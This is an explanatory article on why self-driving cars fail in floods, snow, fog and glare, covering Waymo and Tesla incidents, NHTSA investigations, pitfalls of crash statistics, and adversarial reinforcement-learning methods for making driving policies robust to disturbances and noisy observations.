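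Operators therefore deal with these failures today by restricting the operational design domain, which is reasonable for floods because it keeps cars off flooded roads. But passengers lose the service when walking or cycling is least pleasant, and the restriction becomes less practical as bad weather becomes more common. A taxi company can suspend its service for a few stormy days a year in San Francisco, but would find this much harder in a city with months of snow. Waymo began operating in Denver in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times reported two months later that the company was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions.

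### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies entirely on cameras, which can lose their view of the road, so Tesla added a second system that should detect this and warn the driver.

In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating the system that is meant to warn drivers when poor visibility impairs Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) concludes that in the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In some of these crashes, FSD had also lost track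 of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The analysis now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

The car here failed to detect the vehicle in front, and it also failed to detect that it couldn't see well. The second failure is particularly serious when a human supervises the car, because a driver who receives no warning has less reason to take over. A late warning is not much better. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car needs 57 m to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.9 seconds, so a warning one second before impact comes too late to stop, even for a driver who reacts instantly.

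Tesla has since updated the warning system. By its own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. On 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla how far the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear conditions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Simulating these disturbances realistically would require the same figures. NHTSA also quoted a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asked whether this is accurate.

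In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and whether those changes caused more missed detections. A system that reacts to every hint of fog will often warn the driver or brake for no reason. Tesla asked for more time to answer this question, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline from 12 August to 23 September. The investigation was apparently still at the engineering stage in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it.

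### What crash figures can and can't show

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't establish that the risk is low, because the risk depends on how far those vehicles drove on FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather or light, so Tesla's answer won't include that distance.

The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that the public versions of federal crash records are redacted, which leaves researchers outside the agency with even less information. The nine crashes also provide no evidence about ordinary darkness or rain, because NHTSA's definition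 of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the car cannot clear for itself, and headlights and wipers can deal with many dark or rainy roads.

Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* cites the company's claim that, over 170 million driverless miles, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. This figure combines all weather conditions, and such a figure can look good even if the cars drive badly in storms. Suppose a fleet crashes twenty times as often per mile in storms as in other weather, but drives only 1% of its miles in storms. Its overall crash rate is only 19% higher than if storms made no difference. If the company keeps its cars at the depot during storms, the data won't show even that increase, although the cars are no better at driving in storms.

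The share of crashes that happen in bad weather is also easy to misread, because it depends on how much of the driving is done in bad weather. If a fleet has 10% of its crashes in rain and drives 10% of its miles in rain, its crash rate per mile is the same in wet and dry conditions. If it drives only 2% of its miles in rain, it crashes more than five times as often per mile in the wet as in the dry.

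Companies that test cars with a safety driver can also count disengagements, which occur when the driver takes over or the software hands back control. Disengagements are more frequent than crashes, so they provide more data for statistics, but the count depends heavily on the driver. A nervous driver takes over earlier in the rain than a relaxed one, which raises the count. A driverless taxi has no safety driver to take over, so if it stops in a flooded junction, it may not add to the count.

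So neither Tesla's nine crashes nor Waymo's total gives a crash rate for rain, fog or darkness. The individual cases are more useful because they at least show how a failure happened.

### Which of these failures could a more robust policy prevent?

Wrong decisions like the one in San Antonio seem the most promising target. The car had detected the hazard and had time to slow down, so a better choice based on the same information could have saved it. Designers could add impassable floods to the simulator, with a heavy penalty for entering them. Lowering the friction coefficient would not be enough, because a policy trained on that would also learn to slow down and carry on. The recall documents contain no evidence that Waymo trained its cars this way. A hand-written rule to stop at any water that might be too deep would also have worked, without training.

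Either change would make needless stops more common. SFist guesses that Waymo's cars slowed without stopping because the company had over-corrected an earlier fault that made them stop in traffic at small puddles. Its only evidence is one video of the earlier behaviour, but reducing needless stops does risk making cars fail to stop when they should.

Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 sheets of water in a storm, of which 10 are impassable, and the cars can't tell which. Driving through all of them would lose 10 cars, while stopping at all of them would mean 9,990 needless stops. If losing a car is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the two policies are almost equally bad. Training for the worst case would teach the cars to stop every time. But a depth sensor that recognised 99% of the shallow water, and never mistook deep water for shallow, would leave about 100 needless stops and no lost cars.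 As on the icy bend, better sensing helps more than any choice of training objective.

A policy could also learn to stop in better places. The road is empty in the lane-changing task of Ma and colleagues, so a stopped car blocks no one. Designers who want to keep the car from blocking traffic have to simulate the vehicles behind it and subtract reward for delaying them. The policy might then learn to pull over or turn off before it reaches the water.

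Some stops that block traffic are failures of the whole fleet. When a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos asked remote staff for confirmation at the same time. According to SFist, the company blamed the stoppages on the staff being overwhelmed. In April 2026, at least a hundred Baidu taxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Weather caused neither event, but a storm also affects many cars at once. A policy that trains on one car at a time never encounters a queue for help, and hiring more remote staff or sending out fewer cars would probably help more than training the policy further.

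Robust training helps least when the car fails to perceive something. A policy can't brake for a vehicle that is missing from its observations. It can learn to drive slowly in poor visibility, but only if the car detects that visibility is poor, which Tesla's system apparently failed to do. Better sensors address the problem more directly. Tesla's cars used radar as well as cameras until the company began phasing out radar in 2021, and NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". A narrower operational design domain could also help, for instance by switching FSD off in fog, but the car would still have to recognise the fog.

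How much a policy can do about loss of physical control depends on how much grip remains. It can't help a car that is already floating, so it has to avoid the water beforehand. On snow or ice the tyres still provide some force, and a policy that has trained with low friction can brake earlier and steer more gently. The planner that left its lane in *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning at the Limits of Handling* might have stayed in its lane if it had allowed for the lower grip.

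## How does training against an adversary make a driving policy more robust?

A policy can learn to brake earlier and steer more gently on ice only if its training includes ice. Random sampling rarely produces some of the most harmful disturbances, such as a steady crosswind. Adversarial training replaces random sampling with a second learned policy, the adversary, which chooses the disturbances and earns reward when the driving policy does badly. This section covers adversaries that act on the car's motion and controls. Adversaries that alter what the policy senses call for different defences.

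### The alternating procedure

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of this approach. It is based on the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, if the real road has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force opposing the car's motion. A policy that withstands many different forces should therefore cope with a wrong friction coefficient or a wrong mass, and designers don't have to list every way in which the simulator might be wrong.

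Both policies observe the state at every step and choose their actions at the same time. The game is zero-sum, so if the driving policy earns 3 points in a step, the adversary earns −3. Training then runs as follows:

1. Start both policies with random parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, simulate a batch of rollouts, and adjust the driving policy to raise its return. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
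3. Hold the driving policy fixed, simulate new rollouts, and adjust the adversary to lower that return. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the results settle.

Steps 2 and 3 are both ordinary reinforcement learning, because a fixed opponent is part of the environment, so designers can use a standard training algorithm for each. After training, they discard the adversary and the car uses the driving policy alone.

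The adversary has to keep learning because a fixed one is predictable. Suppose it always pushes the car to the left. The driving policy can learn to always steer slightly to the right, which works well against this adversary but makes the car drift when the push stops. In step 3, the adversary would learn to push to the right, which now does more damage, and the driving policy would have to learn to handle that in the next round of step 2.

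Training alternates between the driving policy and the adversary to approximate an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing alone. In the zero-sum game that Pinto and colleagues define, the driving policy at the equilibrium has the best possible worst-case return. Computing the equilibrium exactly would take far too long because the work grows exponentially with the number of actions.

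Designers control the difficulty by limiting the adversary's force. Pinto and colleagues compare this limit to the share of worst cases used in CVaR, since a stronger adversary makes the policy train on worse cases. With no force, the method becomes ordinary training. If the adversary can push the car off the road whatever the driving policy does, the policy can't learn anything. An adversary can also do things that no driver can, such as changing the friction during a drive.

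Learned adversaries sometimes find disturbances that a designer might overlook. In one test task, a cart moved along a track to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart then had to go even faster to keep the pole up, and could run out of track. A push in the opposite direction would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

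Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, none of which involved a car. They trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 without. On the four harder tasks, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward on average even without disturbances, and they generally lost less when the team changed the robots' mass or the friction. The gain without disturbances is surprising because robust policies usually perform somewhat worse under normal conditions. The gain is smaller when comparing only the best policy from each group. The adversarially trained one scores 7% and 8% higher on two of these tasks and about 1% lower on the other two, so part of the average gain seems to come from fewer failed training runs.

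### Why the alternation can become unstable

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the procedure on linear-quadratic problems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state, the control input and the disturbance, and the cost is a sum of squares. The correct solutions to these problems are known from control theory, so it is easy to see when training goes wrong.

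One of their examples has a single number as its state. If that number is the car's offset from the lane centre, the example becomes

next offset = (2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15m) × offset

Here k is how strongly the driving policy steers back towards the centre, and m is how strongly the adversary pushes. A positive m pushes the car away from the centre, and a negative m pushes it back. If the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, the offset dies away. Otherwise it doesn't, and beyond those limits it grows for ever. Without steering, it grows 2.7-fold at every step, so this car is far less stable than a real one. Each step adds to the cost

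offset² × (1 + k² − 2.07m²)

The driving policy tries to minimise the total and the adversary tries to maximise it. The last term penalises the adversary for the force it uses, as in Morimoto and Doya's method. The best choices are k = 5.50 for the driving policy and m = 0.88 for the adversary.

If training starts with k = 4.6 and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, so the car returns to the centre. If k then stays fixed while the adversary trains, the total cost from a starting offset of 1 rises from 37 at m = 0 to 51 at m = 1, 103 at m = 2 and about 510 at m = 2.4. At m = 2.47, the factor reaches 1 and the total becomes infinite. Every improvement to the adversary therefore brings the car closer to instability, and there is no best adversary at which training could stop. The starting policy is stable in still air but not under the worst disturbance that the game allows. With k = 5.50, the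 total peaks at about 34 when m = 0.88, and the adversary gains nothing by pushing harder.

Stronger steering at the start avoids this failure but can lead to another. With k = 6.6, the policy overcorrects, and the car crosses to the other side of the centre at every step. The adversary does the most harm by pushing it further across, with m = −2.56. If the adversary is then held fixed while the driving policy trains, its push is always towards the centre, so the policy learns to rely on that push and reduces its cost by steering less. Training lowers k past the best value of 5.50. Below 3.78, the car would no longer return to the centre without the adversary's help. Below about 3.5, the penalty subtracted for the adversary's force exceeds all the other costs, and the total becomes negative. The total then falls without limit as k approaches 2.92, where the car becomes unstable even with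 the push.

Zhang and colleagues propose two changes to training. The adversary trains fully before each small update to the driving policy, and the driving policy starts out stable under the worst disturbance the game allows. They prove that, with both changes, every policy along the way keeps the system stable and training reaches the policy with the best worst-case performance. To find a starting policy, they take one that is stable without disturbances and adjust it until its H-infinity norm, which measures how much it amplifies disturbances, drops below 1. From such a start, some faster schemes also worked in their simulations, including one that updates the policy and the adversary at the same time, but others still failed.

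The proof covers only linear systems, so it gives no guarantee for a neural network controlling a car with sliding tyres. But if alternation can fail with one state variable and exact gradients, there is little reason to trust it on a much harder problem. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) add in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable control policy, and too strong an adversary can make the policy less robust. A car near the limit of grip on ice is probably closer to this case than one on a dry road.

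### Limiting the adversary through its reward

The lane-changing experiment by Ma and colleagues had similar problems. With zero-sum rewards, some driving policies became too cautious, and some failed early in training and never recovered. The adversary also tended to use the largest permitted disturbance all the time. This made it predictable, and the driving policy overfitted to it.

Their remedy is a "semi-competitive" game, a kind of general-sum game in which the adversary's reward is

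−(reward of the driving policy) + bonus

The adversary earns 3 bonus points per step if its steering disturbance stays within the limit and another 3 if its acceleration disturbance does. Each bonus is all or nothing, so a disturbance at 99% of the limit earns as much as no disturbance. The bonuses still favour weaker disturbances because the adversary draws each one from a normal distribution around a value it chooses. If it aims exactly at the limit, half the draws earn no bonus. If it aims at 80% of the limit with a standard deviation of 10% of the limit, about 98% of the draws stay inside.

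Ma and colleagues expect the adversary's bonus for weak disturbances to adapt the difficulty to the driving policy. Early in training, the car does badly under any disturbance, so the adversary gains little from a strong one and earns more by using a weak one and collecting the bonus. As the driving policy improves, weak disturbances stop hurting its performance, and the adversary has to use stronger ones, which reduce its bonus.

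The size of the bonus also affects whether the adversary benefits from a crash. The driving policy earns at most 3.5 points per step, and the bonus is up to 6, so an adversary that stays within the limits earns at least 2.5 points per step while the car stays on the road. A crash with 100 steps to go gives it 5 points once but loses it at least 250 in later rewards, before discounting. In the zero-sum game, the same crash could save the adversary from losing up to 350 points. The zero-sum adversary therefore does best by crashing the car as early as possible, while the semi-competitive one does best by keeping it on the road and making it drive badly. The driving policy probably learns more from a full drive under difficult conditions than from half a second before a crash. However, the semi-competitive adversary no longer searches for the disturbances that cause crashes.

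*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a different general-sum reward. In its main driving task, a car has to merge onto a simulated highway while the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. With zero-sum rewards, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane before the merging car could enter it. After that, the driving policy learned only to hit the end of the ramp.

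To prevent this, Huang and colleagues train a third policy, the "oracle", specifically for whatever the adversary is currently doing. Its return shows how well a car could do in that situation. The adversary then maximises

α × (−return of the driving policy) + (1 − α) × return of the oracle

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 1 is the zero-sum game. Some invented returns show how the choice of α changes the adversary's behaviour:

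| Situation the adversary can create | Driving policy | Oracle | Adversary's score, α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow gap | 20 | 90 | −20 | 35 | 90 |
| Almost empty lane | 85 | 95 | −85 | 5 | 95 |

The adversary picks the row with the highest score. With α = 1, it picks the blocked lane, from which the driving policy learns nothing. With α = 0, it picks the almost empty lane, which is too easy. With α = 0.5, it picks the narrow gap, where the driving policy does badly but could do well.

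In the merging task, the car trained with α = 0.5 learned to move through the middle lane straight to the leftmost one, away from the aggressive car. Over the range of aggressiveness tested, it earned far more reward than a car trained with a zero-sum adversary or with none. Huang and colleagues also had an adversary delay the control commands of a simulated lunar lander by up to ten steps. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 produced robust policies, while 0.6 and 1 made them too cautious. Even the better policies scored poorly with delays of more than four steps. The method's main drawback is the extra computation of training the oracle.

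Zero-sum adversaries can apparently also be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, warns that a zero-sum attacker may stop improving, after which the robot's policy overfits to weak attacks. It also uses a non-zero-sum game, but rewards the attacker specifically for making the robot fail, which is close to the opposite of what the bonus in the lane-changing task does. Which correction helps probably depends on how much force the adversary has and how easily the system falls over or crashes.

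### Training against the average opponent

In the alternating procedure, each side trains against the latest version of the other, so the two can end up repeating the same strategies. For example, when the adversary pushes the car left, the driving policy learns to steer right. The adversary then switches to pushing right, and the driving policy unlearns that response.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by training each side against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. After a few rounds, the adversary's average includes pushes to the left and to the right, so a constant steering bias fails about half the time. The driving policy does better if it detects which way the car is moving and corrects for that.

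Ma and colleagues use neural fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious self-play for neural networks. The driving policy and the adversary each have two networks. One learns the best response to the opponent, and the other learns to imitate its own side's past behaviour from a stored sample of 20,000 entries. Each side's best-response network trains against the other side's imitation network. New behaviour is only a small part of the average of past behaviour, so each side faces an opponent that changes gradually. Fictitious self-play has theoretical guarantees for zero-sum games, but they do not carry over to the semi-competitive game, which is not zero-sum.

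### The lane-changing experiment

Ma and colleagues trained five driving policies, one of them with ordinary reinforcement learning and no disturbances. The other four each paired a training method (the alternating procedure or self-play) with a reward type (zero-sum or semi-competitive). The car started in the middle lane at 10 m/s and had to stay there or move to a neighbouring lane.

The adversary can disturb the steering by at most 20% of its maximum. At 10 m/s, a disturbance that large takes the car off the road in about two seconds if the driving policy does not correct it. The policy can steer five times as far, which is more than enough to correct the disturbance if it reacts in time.

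The team ran each policy for 500 ten-second rollouts per test and recorded the average reward without the crash penalty, as a measure of efficiency, and the collision rate. There was nothing on the road to hit, so a "collision" here means that the car left the road.

| Test | What changed | Ordinary policy | Self-play with semi-competitive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed noise | random disturbances from a Pareto distribution | reward fell fastest, but few failures | no failures |
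| New adversary | an adversary trained against the finished policy | no failures at first, then rapid decline | no failures, reward about 400 |
| Limited steering rate | steering changed by at most 4.5° per step, plus random noise | slightly higher reward | fewer failures |
| Different axle positions | axles 0.5 to 2.5 m from the centre of mass, plus random noise | slightly higher reward | fewer failures |

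The highest possible reward is 700, or 3.5 points in each of 200 steps, so a score of 400 leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Only self-play with the semi-competitive reward improved safety consistently. Most of the other adversarial variants did worse than ordinary training on both safety and efficiency, including the alternating procedure with zero-sum rewards, the original method of Pinto and colleagues. Ma and colleagues suggest that the adversary became too strong for the driving policy to recover, so training settled on a poor solution.

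Noisy training may also have contributed. The adversarial methods used batches of 400 samples per update, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary policy. If a sample is one time step, as is usual in this software, 400 samples cover only two full drives. But the successful variant used the same batch size, so batch size can't be the whole explanation.

According to the paper's abstract, the robust policy drives more efficiently as well as more safely. This was true in the test with a new adversary, where the ordinary policy's reward collapsed. But with a limited steering rate or different axle positions, the robust policy earned slightly less reward than the ordinary one. That small loss seems worth accepting for fewer failures.

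The last two tests were meant to show whether the policy would work on a real vehicle, but the team ran them in simulation and left tests on its actual car to future work. The simulated steering limit was fairly mild, since the wheels could still turn from full left to full right in 0.45 seconds. The change in axle positions was more severe. The paper gives the axle distance used in training as both 1.5 m and 1 m. If it was 1.5 m, the same steering angle turned the test cars 0.6 to 3 times as sharply as in training.

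These two tests used uniform noise within the same 20% limits. If the simulator drew new noise at every step, neither test included a sustained disturbance such as a steady crosswind. The heavy-tailed test is harder to interpret. The team varied the Pareto distribution's shape parameter from 1 to 10 and described higher values as more heavy-tailed, but in a standard Pareto distribution, higher values make extreme draws rarer. With the stated settings, the distribution also never produces a value below 1. If 1 represents the 20% limit, every disturbance in this test was at least as large as the maximum allowed in training, unless the simulator capped it.

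The bigger weakness is that the team trained only one policy per method. Results can differ a lot between training runs with the same settings, which is why Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. Some of the gap between the five policies may therefore be luck. In addition, 500 rollouts without a failure are too few to establish that failures are extremely rare. The experiment also lacks a policy trained with random disturbances, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from a learned adversary and how much from training with any disturbances at all.

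### Disturbing the actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary act only through the car's own controls. The designers choose a single weight α between 0 and 1, which the method can use in two ways:

- in the takeover version, the adversary's action replaces the driving policy's action with probability α at each step;
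- in the blended version, the car always carries out a mixture, (1 − α) × the driving policy's action + α × the adversary's action.

Suppose steering runs from −1 (full right) to +1 (full left) and α is 0.1. The driving policy chooses +0.2 and the adversary chooses −1. In the blended version, the car steers at

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.18 − 0.10 = +0.08

In the takeover version, the car steers at +0.2 nine times out of ten and at −1 one time in ten. The average is again +0.08, but the car gets an occasional violent jolt instead of constant weak steering. Tessler and colleagues therefore relate the takeover version to sudden pushes and the blended version to lasting forces, such as the effect of a wrong mass. For a car, a pothole would be a sudden push and a steady crosswind would be a lasting force.

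Designers who use this method don't have to specify a disturbance set, because α implies one, but that set can leave out important disturbances. With α = 0.1, the blended version never reduces full braking by more than 20%. A car that commands 3 m/s² of braking then gets at least 2.4 m/s², whereas on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 it would get only 0.98 m/s². Covering that case would take an α of about 0.34, well above 0.2, the highest value Tessler and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that the method can't handle every kind of worst case.

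The takeover version has the stronger theory. It is a special case of the robust Markov decision process with a rectangular set, and Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges if it can compute each step exactly. This version also always has a best policy that takes the same action every time it is in a given state. In the blended version, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, because the adversary can exploit a predictable policy. In practice, both versions use neural networks. The team has no proof for that case and calls its approach a heuristic.

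In tests on simulated robots, both versions beat ordinary training on most tasks, including when the robots had body masses the policies had not trained on. The takeover version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The blended version was much more sensitive to its settings, and slight changes could radically alter its performance. On the pole-balancing task, the takeover version did worse than ordinary training. The team suggests that the adversary may have been too strong for the policy to solve the task. Performance also fell when the team gave the adversary more updates than the driving policy, although the theory predicts no difference for the takeover version.

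Adversarial training often improved performance even without disturbances, as Pinto and colleagues had also found. To find out why, Tessler and colleagues trained some policies with the robust objective but on data from drives without the adversary's interference. The blended version kept most of its gain, which suggests that the objective itself improves the policy, perhaps by discouraging it from relying on very precise actions. The takeover version lost its gain, so it seems to need the interference as well, possibly because the disturbances make the policy explore situations it would not otherwise reach.

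### Lane-keeping in snow

Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues applied action-robust learning to a simulated car in snow. They call α a probability, but their formula is the blended version, with α = 0.1. They trained four controllers at a friction coefficient of 0.6 and tested them at 0.5 on 50 random routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured tracking error as the root-mean-square distance from the lane centre, which gives large deviations extra weight.

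| Controller | Tracking error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 0.42 m | 0.22 m |
| With adversary | 0.34 m | 0.17 m |
| With adversary and memory | 0.27 m | 0.14 m |
| With adversary and image attention | 0.23 m | 0.11 m |

The memory is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Image attention gives more weight to the useful parts of the camera image.

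Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the adversary, which reduced the error by 19%. Compared with the adversary alone, adding memory reduced the error by another 21%, and adding image attention instead reduced it by 32%. The study did not test memory or attention without an adversary, so they might have worked as well on their own. The controller with image attention also processes camera images directly, while the other three use a separate network to find the lane, so attention may not account for all of its advantage.

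The standard deviations suggest that memory helped by reducing a persistent offset to one side. They measure how much the error varies around its average, and in all four cases they are too small to account for the whole tracking error. The rest must be a persistent offset, roughly 0.36 m for the ordinary method, 0.29 m with the adversary and 0.23 m with memory added. Averaging over routes makes these figures approximate, but they fit the crosswind example, in which a policy without memory could not remove a steady offset.

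These results are weak evidence about driving on ice, because even the test road had more grip than real packed snow. At a coefficient of 0.5, a car driving at 10 m/s can still take a bend with a radius of about 20 m, so at city speeds it would seldom reach the limit of its grip. The artificial snowflakes and missing lane markings may well have been a bigger challenge than the road surface.

The results also don't include a collision rate or show how often the cars failed, although the simulator ended a drive if the car crashed or left its lane. A lower tracking error probably helps prevent failures, because it leaves the car more room before it reaches the edge of its lane. But an average over whole routes can hide a single slide, which can be enough to cause a crash.

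The team also tested two of the controllers on a small model car. The track was made of mats, with patches of oil to reduce grip and artificial snow to disrupt the camera input. They first fine-tuned the controllers on real driving data rather than transferring them directly from the simulator. The controller with image attention followed the track more steadily than the one with memory and recovered better from disturbances, but the paper gives no figures for this. Both controllers had trained with an adversary, so the comparison can't show whether the adversary helped on real hardware.

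## Can a policy be protected against wrong or noisy observations?

Fog, glare and faulty sensors can give a policy wrong observations, so that it chooses an action suited to a different situation. Training against an adversary that pushes the car doesn't prepare a policy for this, so researchers have developed separate defences, most of which use an adversary that alters the observations.

### Errors within a bound

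Suppose the car is in state s, but the policy receives an altered version ŝ, in which every number may be wrong by up to a limit ε (epsilon). The policy chooses an action for ŝ, and the car then moves on from s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this a state-adversarial Markov decision process. (They are a different team from Zhang, Hu and Başar, who studied the stability of adversarial training.)

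B(s) stands for the set of observations that the adversary may substitute in state s. The worst-case return of a fixed policy π then satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where the policy draws its action from π(ŝ), but the reward r and the next state s′ depend on that action and the true state s. In a robust Markov decision process, by contrast, the adversary changes the transition probabilities and the policy knows the true state. In a partially observable one, the observation errors follow fixed probabilities and don't aim to do harm.

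The recursion gives the worst-case return of any fixed policy, but finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best in every state and never needs to choose at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither property generally holds once an adversary controls the observations. In one of their examples, the adversary can make states that call for different actions look alike. The policy that is normally best then gets no reward, while one that acts at random still gets some. There may also be no policy that is best in every state, because a policy sometimes has to give up reward in one state to gain it in another.

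### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues therefore try to limit the damage. They prove that the adversary can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted error can cause. The constant is

2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest reward per step

With γ = 0.99, this is about 19,800 times the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, the return can't exceed 100 times the largest reward, so the theorem is useful only if errors change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. The theorem is a good reason to keep the actions steady, but it doesn't guarantee safety in practice.

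The remedy is to penalize the policy during training for how much a wrong observation can change its action. For each state the car visits, an inner search finds the permitted observation that changes the action most. For continuous actions such as braking, the penalty grows with the square of that change.

For example, suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s and measures the gap with an error of up to 2 m. It could follow one of two policies:

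- the abrupt policy brakes at 6 m/s² once the measured gap falls below 20 m, and not at all before that;
- the gradual policy starts to brake at a measured gap of 34.8 m and brakes 0.2 m/s² harder for every metre closer.

With correct measurements, both cars stop about 1.25 m short of the vehicle. If the true gap is 19 m but the reading is 21 m, the abrupt policy releases the brakes completely. Its action changes by 6 m/s², giving a squared change of 36. The gradual policy's braking changes by only 0.4 m/s², giving a squared change of 0.16.

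A brief error affects the gradual policy much less. If the measured gap is 2 m too long for 0.1 seconds just as the abrupt policy should start braking, the car travels another 1.5 m before it brakes and hits the vehicle at 1.7 m/s. With the same error, the gradual policy stops the car less than 10 cm further on. But if the measured gap is 2 m too long throughout, both cars hit the vehicle at about 3 m/s, because each does everything 2 m too late. The penalty doesn't prevent small changes in the action from adding up over many steps. To avoid this collision, the policy would have to start braking earlier.

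### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated robots and Atari games, not on cars. The table gives average rewards for three walking robots. The "strongest attack" is whichever of five attacks lowered the reward most.

| Robot | Ordinary policy, no error | Ordinary, random error | Ordinary, strongest attack | With penalty, random error | With penalty, strongest attack |
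|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 733 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

The penalty roughly doubled the hopper's reward under the strongest attack and increased the humanoid's almost sevenfold. Simply training on attacked observations worked badly. When the adversary interfered in half the training steps, the hopper's reward without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174.

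The results also depend heavily on the attack used for testing, because a weak attack can make an unprotected policy look robust. An established attack lowered the ordinary walker's reward only from 4,620 to 4,589, while one the team designed lowered it to 914.

### Driving studies up to 2024

Xiangkun He's group at Nanyang Technological University applied these ideas to driving in *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022). The policy decides only whether the car keeps its lane or moves left or right, and a conventional rule controls the speed. The adversary rescales the observed state and adds an offset, both within limits. It finds the most disruptive combination by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier attempts to choose the next one. This search needs access only to the policy's outputs.

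Training then maximises the reward while keeping the average change in the lane-change probabilities below a threshold. It enforces this threshold with a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that increases when the policy exceeds it. The team reports that the method performs better and is more robust than the baselines at three traffic densities in the SUMO simulator. But a large change in the action isn't necessarily dangerous, since the adversary could succeed by making the car change lanes on an empty road.

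The group's 2023 study of merging from highway on-ramps added a learned adversary that simulates environmental disturbances. *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) uses an adversary to search for observation errors that cause collisions. Another 2024 paper by He, Huang and Lv combines robust training with a check on whether each action is safe.

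According to Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, the adversary in defence-aware training is still limited because it optimises each time step separately and so can't plan a series of small errors that leads to a crash later. The gap that always reads 2 m too long is a simple example of such a series.

### IGCARL: an adversary that plans ahead

In IGCARL, Fan and colleagues train the adversary by reinforcement learning, so it can learn to take actions that gain nothing immediately but lead to a collision later. They set up training as a general-sum game. The adversary gets one point for a collision and nothing otherwise, while the driving policy gets up to one point per step for speed and loses one for a collision. In a zero-sum game, the adversary could also score by slowing the car down, which would teach the driving policy little about avoiding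 crashes.

Each step of the game works as follows:

1. The adversary receives the correct observation and picks the acceleration it wants the car to choose.
2. A search in 50 small steps alters the observation, within the limit ε, to bring the policy's output close to that acceleration.
3. The driving policy acts on the altered observation.

The driving policy must satisfy two constraints. The consistency constraint keeps its actions on correct and altered observations close together, much like the penalty of Zhang and colleagues. The collision constraint uses the adversary's learned estimate of how likely each action is to end in a collision, and requires the policy to choose actions with low estimates when observations are correct. Without the collision constraint, a policy trained only on altered observations might learn to correct for errors even when there are none.

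The test was a simulated unprotected left turn, in which the car must cross oncoming traffic without a signal to stop the other vehicles. The policy controls only the car's acceleration. It observes the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. Each evaluation covered 200 runs, and a run succeeded if the car reached its target lane without a collision. The ordinary policy below uses soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

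| Limit ε | Ordinary soft actor-critic | Defence-aware training | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
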